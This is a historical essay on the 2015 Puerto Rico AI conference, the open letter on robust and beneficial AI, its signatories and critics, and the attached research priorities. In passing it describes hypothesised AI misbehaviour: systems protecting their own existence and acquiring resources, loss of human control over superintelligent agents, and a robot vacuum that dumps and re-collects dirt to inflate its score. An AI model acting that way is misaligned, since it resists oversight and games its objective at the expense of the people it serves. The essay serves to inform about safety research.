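# The 2015 Puerto Rico AI conference, the research priorities letter and the first AI safety grants

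## Machine learning and AI risk research before 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit working on large-scale risks from technology, held a closed meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the future of artificial intelligence. The guests included machine learning researchers from universities and companies, and people who had spent years studying how very capable AI might go wrong. The meeting led to an open letter asking for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and a longer paper that set out possible lines of work. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave FLI 10 million dollars to pay for such research. On 1 July 2015 FLI announced thirty-seven grants, funded by Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell.

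Some of the people building AI and the people worried about it had been talking for years before 2015, and at least one of the worried had invested in a leading AI start-up. Yet a speaker on *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about the period, recalls that the two groups "mostly didn't talk to each other" beforehand, and that each thought the other crazy or reckless. It is therefore unclear whether the events of 2015 brought two estranged groups together or made public a link that already existed. Even people who knew each other did not necessarily share a research problem. In 2014, one group trained systems on data, while much of the other's technical work concerned agents that nobody could build.

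### What learning systems could do by the end of 2014

In machine learning, a branch of AI, programmers write a model with many adjustable numbers and a procedure that changes those numbers until the model fits a body of data or experience. The system's behaviour is not written out by hand, and it depends on the data as well as the code. *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides by the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, gives the example of RoboBrain, a project in which robots learned to recognise from video what a person was doing and to anticipate what would come next.

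Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below, using weights adjusted by training, and passes the results upward. In a network that processes photographs, the lower layers typically respond to edges and the higher ones to whole objects. Facebook's face recognition worked this way. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, as Selman points out, but they needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work well. Many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime, and few people in the field expected the advance.

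In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can, without being told which action was right. The best-known example was DQN, a program from the London company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen and the score. According to *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Quanta Magazine's interview with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, DQN outplayed people within hours, though it began with no built-in concept of bullets, aliens, or even left and right. The full results appeared in *Nature* early in 2015, but an earlier Atari demonstration had already helped persuade Google to buy DeepMind in 2014. DQN did badly at games that call for long plans, such as fetching a key to open a door, because it could not represent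 "unlock the door" as a single step.

### The AI risk researchers and their theory

The oldest of the organisations that studied AI risk was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. He first aimed to speed AI up, but came to think that a machine far more intelligent than people could be a danger to them, and from 2005 the institute concentrated on that danger. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and worked from Berkeley. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that the institute started from an idea the statistician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. Good's idea, which he called an intelligence explosion, was that past some threshold an AI could improve its own design, the improved version could find further improvements, and human abilities would fall far behind.

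At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which opened in 2005 and studied threats to humanity's long-term survival, including AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge had a similarly broad remit. One of its founders was Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who gave money to several such groups. Tallinn wanted technical results from them. He told GiveWell (2011) that developing tools to deal with AI risk was clearly a more valuable task for MIRI's predecessor than raising awareness of it.

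MIRI set out to develop mathematical tools. Its work began from an idealised agent that assigns a probability P(o | a) to each outcome o of each action a, and has a utility function U that scores every outcome. The agent chooses the action for which the sum of P(o | a) × U(o) over all outcomes is largest. No physical machine can carry out that sum in full; Russell told Quanta Magazine that perfect rationality would mean optimising over the entire future of the universe. The idealised agent can still be informative as a limiting case. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), examined agents that learn to act optimally in unknown environments and provably set an upper bound on the performance of any general-purpose agent a computer could run.

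Soares and Fallenstein examined problems with this ideal in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's first technical agenda. An agent in the real world is part of the world it has to model. It must assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to check, a problem called logical uncertainty. If it builds a successor more intelligent than itself, it needs grounds for trusting its successor's choices without being able to predict them. The theory of what counts as a good decision was also unfinished. These topics fill about six pages of the agenda, while designs that tolerate error and the learning of human values take up about a page each.

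MIRI worked at this level because, according to its *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, little was known about how very capable systems would be built. It looked instead for basic concepts that engineers might need later. Shane Legg, by then a co-founder of DeepMind, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same ignorance in a 2011 interview. He thought some theoretical questions were worth pursuing, but that an abstract analysis would be very shaky until people had a concrete understanding of what human-level AI was. MIRI's approach was still disputed in 2022, when Rice and Manheim's *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* counted its programme among the most controversial and ambitious in the field.

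MIRI also had this argument in person with outsiders. On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, met Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell and two Stanford researchers: Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science, and Dario Amodei, a postdoc in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The transcript in MIRI (2014) is edited and paraphrased, so its wording is approximate, but the positions are clear. Muehlhauser thought the quickest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower methods. He wanted safety in the architecture from the beginning, as in autopilot software. Steinhardt doubted that this was necessary. He thought that the more technical work researchers did on safety, the later in development they could add it.

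Amodei described a hypothetical vision system that Google might build from a neural network, and asked whether it would be unsafe to put it into a carefully designed AI if nobody could tell exactly what was going on inside it. Yudkowsky was mostly untroubled, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and that the module made no decisions about what to do. He feared a learned component that chose actions, and above all one that could rewrite the system, since a mistake there might permanently change the system's purposes.

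Steinhardt then pressed Yudkowsky on testing. Yudkowsky said that he trusted statistical guarantees under their stated conditions. If a system passes 1,000 trials, and the next trial is an independent draw from the same distribution, its chance of failing is less than one in a thousand. (Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from no opinion about the failure rate, gives 1 in 1,002.) He did not think that a superintelligent system acting in the world would be another draw from that distribution. Machine learning researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between a system's training data and the data it encounters in use. Both groups could recognise this problem, even if they disagreed about whether theorems or experiments would help solve it.

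In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that MIRI's difficulty with other researchers perhaps had more to do with culture and communication than with long chains of unfamiliar argument, according to MIRI's summary of the exchange (MIRI, 2014). He said he would have talked about badly engineered software and the spread of autonomous systems. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar paper, called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people were not excited by the framing. A year later the open letter, as printed with *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was much closer to Steinhardt's framing than to MIRI's.

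### Earlier contacts between the two groups

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research convened a panel on long-term AI futures, which he chaired with Selman. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main American scientific society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists twenty-five participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, but nobody from MIRI or FHI. Nineteen of them met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

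The chairs did not think their own field was in a comparable position. The biologists had faced a sudden new power and a recent moratorium, whereas AI scientists admitted that they found their progress a little disappointing. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. One subgroup wanted to explain to the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panellists still agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex computational systems. A second subgroup favoured machine learning that could explain its reasoning, goals and uncertainties to people. The panel therefore endorsed a fair part of the research that the 2015 letter would later ask for, although it rejected the AI risk researchers'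 central premise.

About five years later, Selman said that sentiment had shifted among a good fraction of AI researchers, mainly because of advances in machine perception. For decades, researchers had developed methods for planning and reasoning on the assumption that something else would supply the inputs. Stanley, the robot car of 2005, drove practically "blind". Once systems could see and hear, those methods had inputs to work with. Selman found no consensus about what to do. He doubted that the field could restrict underlying technologies such as face recognition, but thought it might agree on safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate module to monitor it.

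The two groups overlapped at DeepMind. Legg had won a prize from MIRI's predecessor for his work. He met Demis Hassabis at University College London in 2009, TIME reports, and the two founded the company with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. In his 2011 interview, Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 and called AI his number one risk for the century. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping to connect the company to the investor Peter Thiel. Hassabis got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, and Thiel later invested about 2.25 million dollars, according to Business Insider. Tallinn's investment fund joined later rounds and ended up owning about one per cent. These ties went back years, but they involved only a handful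 of people at a single company and did not amount to a research programme.

Russell was a different sort of link between AI risk research and machine learning, because he had standing across the whole field. He had written its standard textbook with Peter Norvig, and the first edition, in 1994, already had a section headed "What if we do succeed?" By May 2014 he sat on CSER's advisory board. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* reproduces his argument that the danger comes from very good decision-making in the service of a utility function that does not quite match human values, together with the tendency of any sufficiently capable system to protect its own existence and acquire resources. The argument did not require machines to be conscious or malevolent. To address the problem, he proposed work that a machine learning laboratory could take up. In inverse reinforcement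 learning, a machine watches a person's behaviour and infers what they are trying to achieve. A household robot that sees its owner stumble out of bed every morning and grind coffee beans should work out that the owner values coffee.

### What changed in 2014

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, gave the fullest statement of the argument. As GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* summarises it, AI could go very quickly from roughly human-level to far more intelligent, the result could be an extremely powerful agent with objectives at odds with human interests, and humanity might not survive. Russell liked to cite Bostrom's example of a machine that is asked to make paperclips and turns the planet into a junkyard of them. Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear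 weapons.

In *Stephen Hawking*, an article published in The Independent that spring, before the book appeared, Stephen Hawking, Russell and the MIT physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek warned that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Russell was the only AI researcher among them. They complained that little serious research went on outside four nonprofits, CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on CSER's advisory board, as Moss (2014) noted at Cambridge, and Tegmark had just helped to found FLI, so their view was less independent than it looked to a newspaper reader.

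Tegmark, Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna, who later became a research scientist at DeepMind, founded FLI in 2014. The usual date for the founding is March, though Future of Life Institute's *Our history* puts it in May, when the institute held its launch event at MIT. Tallinn had also co-founded CSER, which welcomed FLI in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). FLI's purpose covered biotechnology and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and the launch reflected that breadth. The actor Alan Alda chaired a panel of Tallinn, Wilczek, the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, and the technology scholar Andrew McAfee. None of the five panelists was a machine learning researcher. FLI tried to bring such researchers into the discussion with the Puerto Rico meeting, a little over seven months later.

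## The Puerto Rico meeting and the open letter, January 2015

The meeting, titled "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from the evening of Friday 2 January 2015 to lunch on Monday 5 January. FLI did not discuss it publicly until it was over. Nine of the eleven people on the scientific organising committee worked in AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Russell and his co-author Norvig, by then a research director at Google; Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel; Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman of DeepMind; Francesca Rossi of the University of Padua, president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence; and Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London. The other two were Tegmark and the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Nobody on the committee came from MIRI or FHI,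 so AI researchers wary of those organisations would still have found eminent colleagues among the hosts.

Tallinn paid for the meeting, with support from FLI and CSER. According to Open Philanthropy, FLI later estimated that a second conference would cost at least 150,000 dollars, which gives some idea of the scale. No journalists attended. FLI also invoked the Chatham House rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015) sets out FLI's own, stricter version, under which nobody's talk or remarks could be shared without that person's permission.

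### The programme

The programme had four themes, and Saturday morning began with a review talk on each. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington spoke on AI and the law, Brynjolfsson on AI and economics, Richard Sutton on how and when people might create human-level AI, and Russell on the long-term future of AI. Sutton, of the University of Alberta, had done some of the founding work in reinforcement learning and co-written its standard textbook. Each theme then had a three-hour session, typically a few twenty-minute talks followed by a panel. After lunch on Saturday and Sunday, participants had more than two hours for small-group discussions on the beach.

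In the Saturday afternoon session, McAfee, James Manyika of the consultancy McKinsey and Michael Osborne, who co-led a machine learning group at Oxford, spoke about how to get the economic benefits of AI without too much damage to the labour market.

On Sunday morning, participants discussed whether human-level AI would come, when, and by what route. The organisers suggested engineered systems and whole brain emulation as possible routes. The speakers, who all worked on learning systems, were Hassabis, Dileep George of the Californian start-up Vicarious, and Tom Mitchell, who had founded Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. The panel included Sutton, Rossi and two other AI researchers, Joscha Bach and Richard Mallah. The organisers wanted to wait until the afternoon to discuss what would follow human-level AI, whether such machines would have goals, and ethics.

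Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in the afternoon session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" The panelists were Legg, Shanahan, Yudkowsky and Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist who had predicted in 1993 that superhuman AI would end the human era. They were to discuss the likely outcomes of an intelligence explosion, how to make a good outcome more probable, whether people could contain such a system, and whether "friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for AI with goals that are good for people, was possible. The AAAI panel that Selman had co-chaired six years earlier had no members from MIRI or FHI. Here he spoke in the same session as Bostrom of FHI, and Yudkowsky of MIRI was on a panel with Legg, a founder of DeepMind.

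Monday morning was devoted to law and ethics, with talks by the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene; Heather Roff of the University of Denver, who studied autonomous weapons; and David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown. Self-driving cars raised a liability problem, according to the programme, because if they halved the 32,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers would receive 16,000 lawsuits and no thanks.

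Machine learning researchers gave six of the seventeen talks. Bostrom and Tallinn were the only speakers from the organisations that worked on AI risk. No session dealt mainly with technical ways of making a learning system reliable, and the programme listed how to ensure that autonomous systems do what people want under law and ethics. The technical detail went into the research priorities document, which drew on the participants' comments, but the programme does not show how much of it came from the sessions.

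### Who attended

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) contains short biographies of 77 participants. The count below puts each person in one group. Founders, staff and members of MIRI, FHI, CSER and FLI go under AI risk, whatever else they did. Everyone else goes under the main work their biography describes. Founders of AI companies count as machine learning researchers if they did research, and as industry if they mainly ran the business.

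| Group | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 14 | Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Paul Christiano, Tom Dietterich, Dileep George, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, Tom Mitchell, Laurent Orseau, Michael Osborne, Stuart Russell, Jacob Steinhardt, Ilya Sutskever, Richard Sutton, Adrian Weller |
| Other AI | 13 | Rossi, Selman, Shanahan, Bach and nine others |
| AI risk | 20 | Six people from FHI, six from FLI, five from MIRI, two from CSER, and Tallinn, who co-founded both CSER and FLI |
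| Economics and law | 8 | Five people in economics and business research, three lawyers |
| Industry and donors | 14 | Musk, Suleyman, Scott Phoenix of Vicarious, Howie Lempel of GiveWell and ten others |
| Other scholars | 8 | Ethicists, scientists and Vinge |

AI risk is the largest group, but its lead over machine learning depends partly on where to put people who fit both. Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley who had won prizes for work in algorithms and learning theory, and he collaborated with MIRI. Steinhardt, the Stanford student, had argued with Yudkowsky in 2013 about testing. Orseau had joined DeepMind only four months earlier, after academic work on the theory of general AI. Legg had called AI his number one risk for the century, and Russell sat on CSER's advisory board. If all five changed groups, machine learning would have nine people and AI risk would have 25.

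The other groups also included people like this. Krakovna was a founder of FLI and a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard, and Mallah, an FLI member, led AI research at a software company. Nicholas Hay, one of Russell's students, was interested in systems that learn human values. Bill Hibbard, who worked on visualisation and machine intelligence in Wisconsin, had written a book on ethical AI. Robin Hanson, an economist, was a research associate at FHI. In all, about ten of the 77 had ties to both groups before they arrived, which suggests that the meeting widened an existing connection.

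Eleven participants worked for Google, counting DeepMind. Nobody in the biographies worked for Facebook, Baidu, Microsoft or IBM. Sutskever, then at Google, was the only one of the fourteen machine learning researchers whose biography mentioned neural networks, although DeepMind had used a neural network to build DQN. The academics who had done most to revive deep learning did not come to San Juan, though several signed the letter.

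It is not entirely clear from the biographies who attended. A group photograph names 79 people, seven of whom, including the writer Sam Harris, have no biography. Another five people have a biography but are not in the photograph. That makes 84 names, compared with "about 80" in FLI's own accounts. Horvitz and Norvig, two of the organisers, are in neither list, so they may not have attended.

### What the participants reported

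Nate Soares, a MIRI researcher who became its executive director later that year, gave the warmest account. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he recalls that he arrived expecting to hear objections to the idea that superintelligent machines pose a serious risk. Instead he found a "rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them. According to MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, the institute had put together its technical agenda for the conference, including six of his papers.

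Soares had a reason to describe a breakthrough, because he published his account the day before MIRI opened a summer fundraiser and used it to thank the donors who had made the change possible. The consensus he reports is also rather limited, since people can agree that many challenges lie ahead without agreeing that superintelligence is one of them.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), the director of CSER, came away with a different emphasis. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he explained the timing of the meeting by the success of deep learning and other statistical methods, which had made effects on society that once seemed remote look pressing. He wrote mostly about automated jobs, accidents with self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and systems that nobody can entirely understand or predict. One of his examples was the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms contributed to a sudden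 collapse in share prices. He asked whether people could ever be perfectly confident that a powerful system would do what they wanted and, if not, whether they could build in limits that allowed only safe actions. He discussed human-level AI near the end, describing it as at least decades and possibly centuries away. CSER worked on threats to humanity's survival, so he probably chose this order with the public in mind.

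GiveWell had been trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the case for AI risk. It paused that work when it heard about the conference, and sent people there to look for good counter-arguments. In August 2015 GiveWell reported that it had made fairly extensive attempts to find sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risk, including at the meeting, and had found them largely unconvincing. This is better evidence than a fundraising post, but GiveWell was already familiar with the subject. Its main advisers on it, Amodei and Steinhardt, had been debating it with MIRI since 2013.

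The participants disagreed about when human-level AI would arrive. A poll asked the AI researchers there for the year by which they thought it at least 50 per cent likely. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the median answer as 2045, though some guessed hundreds of years or more. An earlier poll by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, which reached four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, had a similar result. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* reports a combined median of 2040 for even odds, with a response rate of 31 per cent. FLI does not give the number of people who answered in San Juan or the spread of their answers. By the count above, only 27 researchers in machine learning and other parts of AI were there, and all had accepted an invitation to a conference on the future of AI, so their answers are weak evidence of opinion in the field as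 a whole.

Much of the rest is unknown because of the secrecy rule. FLI posted slides for thirteen of the seventeen talks, but not for those by Calo, Vladeck, Hassabis and Musk. There is therefore no public record of what Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said about building human-level AI or what Musk said about an intelligence explosion. There is also no public record of the panels or the sessions on the beach. Outsiders can't tell whether Legg and Yudkowsky agreed, what the sceptics objected to, or whether anyone changed their mind. The rule probably made people franker, but it also means that the claim of a consensus can't be checked against anything except the accounts of people who wanted one.

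### The letter

The main public evidence of agreement is the open letter. FLI drafted it and circulated it at the meeting, as a participant's entry in the records of the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) confirms. Tegmark, whom the letter lists as its contact, was looking for common ground between people who saw superintelligent AI as a threat to human existence and people who thought one-sided coverage of such threats was damaging the field's reputation. The letter doesn't identify who drafted it. At the end of the year AI Magazine, AAAI's journal, printed it as Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues' *Letter to the Editor* (2015), with ten authors. They are the first ten signatories on FLI's list, in the same order, so the byline is not good evidence of who wrote the letter.

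Sources disagree by a day about when the letter came out. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) is dated 11 January and contains the full text, with more than 70 signatories. Other accounts give 12 January, when the first newspaper reports appeared. The 11th was a Sunday, so the letter probably went online that weekend and the press picked it up on Monday. FLI's page is now dated 28 October 2015, probably because the institute launched a new website that month.

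The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, has four paragraphs. In the first, the signatories describe the previous twenty years of AI as work on intelligent agents, which are systems that perceive and act in some environment. Intelligence here means roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. They credit shared theory, data and processing power for successes in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation and driverless vehicles. In the second paragraph, they say that once a technique is good enough to sell, a small improvement is worth a great deal of money, which attracts more investment in research. They call the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable", and so think it is important to find out how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding "potential pitfalls".

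In the third paragraph, the signatories ask for more research on keeping AI systems robust and beneficial as they become more capable. They add that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", refer to the attached document for examples of such research, and say that it will need economists, lawyers and philosophers as well as computer scientists. In the last paragraph, they repeat that the work is important and timely, and that researchers can start on it now.

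The letter does not mention extinction or use the words "risk", "danger", "safety" or "superintelligence". It does not forecast when human-level AI will arrive or call for regulation, a pause or a particular sum of money. It comes closest to the AI risk researchers' central worry when it refers to the AAAI panel on long-term AI futures, which had been sceptical of that worry. The attached document does discuss loss of control over very capable systems, as one subject among many.

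### What a signature meant

"Essentially everyone" at the meeting had signed the open letter by the time it ended, according to *2015*, FLI's review of its year (Conn, 2015). The first newspaper reports put the number of signatories at over 150. It later passed 8,000, and the counter on FLI's page shows 11,251. Because anyone could add a name, the list of prominent researchers who signed is more informative than the total.

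Three leaders of the deep learning revival signed the letter without having been in San Juan: Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Google, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory. So did Leslie Pack Kaelbling of MIT, who founded the Journal of Machine Learning Research, Christopher Bishop of Microsoft, Vincent Vanhoucke of Google and Tom Schaul of DeepMind. Dietterich, Mitchell, Sutskever, Osborne, Weller and all three founders of DeepMind attended the meeting and signed. FLI's selection of prominent names includes all fourteen machine learning researchers in the table except Sutton, who may be among the thousands of other signatories. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Soares and most of their colleagues also signed.

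By signing the letter, researchers expressed the opinion that research on robust and beneficial AI was important and timely. Signing did not oblige them to do or fund such research or to slow down other work, nor did it imply agreement with everything in the attached document, which the signatories present as a set of examples. Someone who cared only about software errors in driverless cars could sign in good faith, and so could someone who expected an intelligence explosion.

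The signatories could have had a range of motives, so the list of names is hard to use as evidence about AI risk. GiveWell said it was uncertain how far they saw themselves as supporting research on loss of control, but argued that the signatures were a reason for concern either way. If the researchers did support such work, their opinion counted in its favour. Otherwise, they had signed without any disclaimer that GiveWell knew of, which suggested that people well placed to examine the question had not engaged with it.

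The second half of that argument seems weaker than the first. A busy professor might agree with the four paragraphs, notice a page or two in the attachment that seemed far-fetched, and see no need to object publicly. Some signatories did voice reservations publicly within weeks. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), Bengio and George both objected to claims of extreme danger. Bengio worried that such claims would confuse the public, put off students and investors, and perhaps lead disturbed people to attack researchers. George, who had spoken at the meeting and whose name is ninth on the list, said that researchers had a duty to teach the public the difference between Hollywood and reality.

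### The press and the critics

The letter got far more attention than the AAAI panel had. Galef (2015), writing for FLI in *January 2015 Newsletter*, counted fifteen outlets that covered it, from the Financial Times to Industry Week. Selman said at the time that he wanted AI researchers to pay more attention to safety, and the public to be informed without being alarmed. BBC News, however, reported that experts had pledged to "rein in AI research", though the letter contains no pledge and its signatories ask for more research. World Book's *Scientists and Tech Leaders Warn of Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2015), a notice from the encyclopaedia publisher, began with Musk and Hawking and then turned immediately to science fiction about machines conquering humanity.

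A journalist at Popular Science was annoyed enough to write a reply, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*. He called the letter and its attachment remarkably even-handed, and compared the most ominous passage he could find, which was not ominous, with headlines from CNET and the BBC. He described the text fairly, but the reporters had not made up the fear, since Hawking and Musk had both given much darker warnings in 2014. Journalists attributed statements made elsewhere by some famous signatories to everyone who signed.

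The famous names brought publicity but also irritated many AI researchers. Later in January Bill Gates said that he did not understand why some people were not concerned about superintelligence. Popular Science then published *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better*, in which the writer asked for any sign that superintelligence was a tangible threat or even a serious research priority, and printed AI researchers' answers at length. In April an AI researcher complained in TechCrunch's *Stop Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak was "poisoning the well", as Musk, Hawking and Gates had done before him, for fear of something he did not truly understand. Wozniak, Musk and Hawking had all signed the letter. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, also thought that the press paid too much attention to such people.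 She recommended the blogger Scott Alexander's survey of what AI researchers had said about the risks, which included only people with a strong record in the field.

Some of the criticism was about tone. Jaron Lanier, a technology writer who worked at Microsoft, says in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), "This is not an honest conversation", and calls the subject really one of religion. He criticizes the people concerned but does not address their argument. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex", but he also had an argument, which Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes. He thought the dystopian picture confuses intelligence with autonomy. A system may be very good at answering questions or making predictions and still do nothing on its own initiative.

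Etzioni had also signed the letter, and his point is a real difficulty for Bostrom's scenario. GiveWell accepted a version of it, noting that people could lose control of an advanced AI only if the system worked as an agent that chose actions by their likely results. GiveWell thought that useful tools without this design might well come first. But people also build agents on purpose, which weakens Etzioni's point. DQN was a simple agent, and its makers had said they wanted to go much further. Intelligence may not produce autonomy by itself, but developers could still build systems with both if customers ask for them.

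Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, became the best-known sceptic. He compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point was that Mars may be overcrowded one day, but nobody can do useful work on the problem before anyone has landed there. In December 2015 he moved the comparison to Alpha Centauri, as Future of Life Institute's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015) records. He was speaking at a symposium on the effects of machine learning on society, organised by Weller, Osborne and Shanahan, who had all been in San Juan. LeCun and Legg also spoke there.

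FLI replied in its list of myths about AI that Ng did care about safety, but expected human-level AI later than others did and so prioritized more immediate problems. FLI also compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. It argued that the safety problems might take decades to solve, so it would be unwise to start the night before somebody switched the machine on. The comparison addresses the objection that the danger is improbable, but Ng also objected that early work would be wasted. Research done thirty years too soon may turn out to be about the wrong kind of machine, in which case, unlike insurance, it might not help even if the danger became real.

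GiveWell thought the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades off, and conceded that people might do the most important work later, when the risks were easier to understand, and make the early efforts redundant. It still favoured starting, because many of the experts in Müller and Bostrom's poll had given a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years, a research field takes a long time to build up, and some of the work would also help with short-term problems. Ng could have accepted the last reason without changing his estimate, so the disagreement was smaller over research on existing learning systems than over MIRI's theory of agents that did not yet exist.

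The accusation that the effort was anti-AI had been around since the meeting. When Russell mentioned in his talk the idea that only luddites who knew little about AI were worried about it, the audience laughed loudly. In December Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the charge in earnest. He called the people behind the research agenda luddites and "AI detractors" whose paranoia would stifle innovation. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called this bizarre and pointed out that it contradicted the experts on a panel Atkinson had chaired the previous summer. The charge is hard to defend as a description of the signatories, who included the founders of DeepMind and the heads of several of the largest AI laboratories. Atkinson's worry about the effect on public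 opinion was more reasonable, and Bengio, who had signed, shared part of it.

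## What the research priorities document proposed

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at FHI, wrote the document attached to the open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which detailed the proposed research. A draft dated 23 January 2015 survives, and AI Magazine published the final text, ten pages including references, at the end of December. The document sets out short-term priorities for systems already in use or close to it, and long-term priorities that would matter if AI came to outperform people at most mental tasks.

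### Economics, law and ethics

The short-term list starts with economics. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and with what effect on wages. They cited the argument that AI would make humanity much richer overall, but thought automation might also concentrate income among fewer people. They asked which policies could help, from changes in education to a basic income, and what allows people to live well without having to work. Their examples of people who did not need to work were aristocrats and present-day citizens of Qatar. They also doubted that GDP per person would remain a useful measure in a heavily automated economy.

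On law and ethics, the research priorities document repeated the San Juan programme's puzzle about lawsuits over self-driving cars. Its other questions included how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against the near certainty of expensive damage, and whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban autonomous weapons and then enforce the ban. Another was what a right to privacy means once software can interpret camera footage, phone calls and emails. These are questions for economists, lawyers and philosophers, and few of them depend on whether a system learns.

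### Verification, validity, security and control

The computer science section begins with Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni's 1994 warning that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe. (Etzioni later spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".) Russell, Dewey and Tegmark then divide the research on robustness into four areas.

Verification is the problem of proving that a system has certain formal properties, which the document sums up as "Did I build the system right?" The document's main example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

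Validity, or "Did I build the right system?", is the problem of ensuring that a system that meets its formal requirements does not also behave in unwanted ways. The example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner asks it to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again. With 100 grams of dirt in the room, a robot that collects it once scores 100, while one that then dumps and re-collects it nine times scores 1,000. To avoid this, the owner should have asked for a clean floor instead.

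Security means preventing deliberate manipulation by unauthorised people. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" cites Heartbleed and the Bash bug, two flaws in widely used software. DARPA, the American military research agency, was paying for hardware and software designed together to block flaws of that type. Control means keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running, which the document puts as the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Self-driving cars were the test case, because the car and the driver have to hand the steering back and forth safely.

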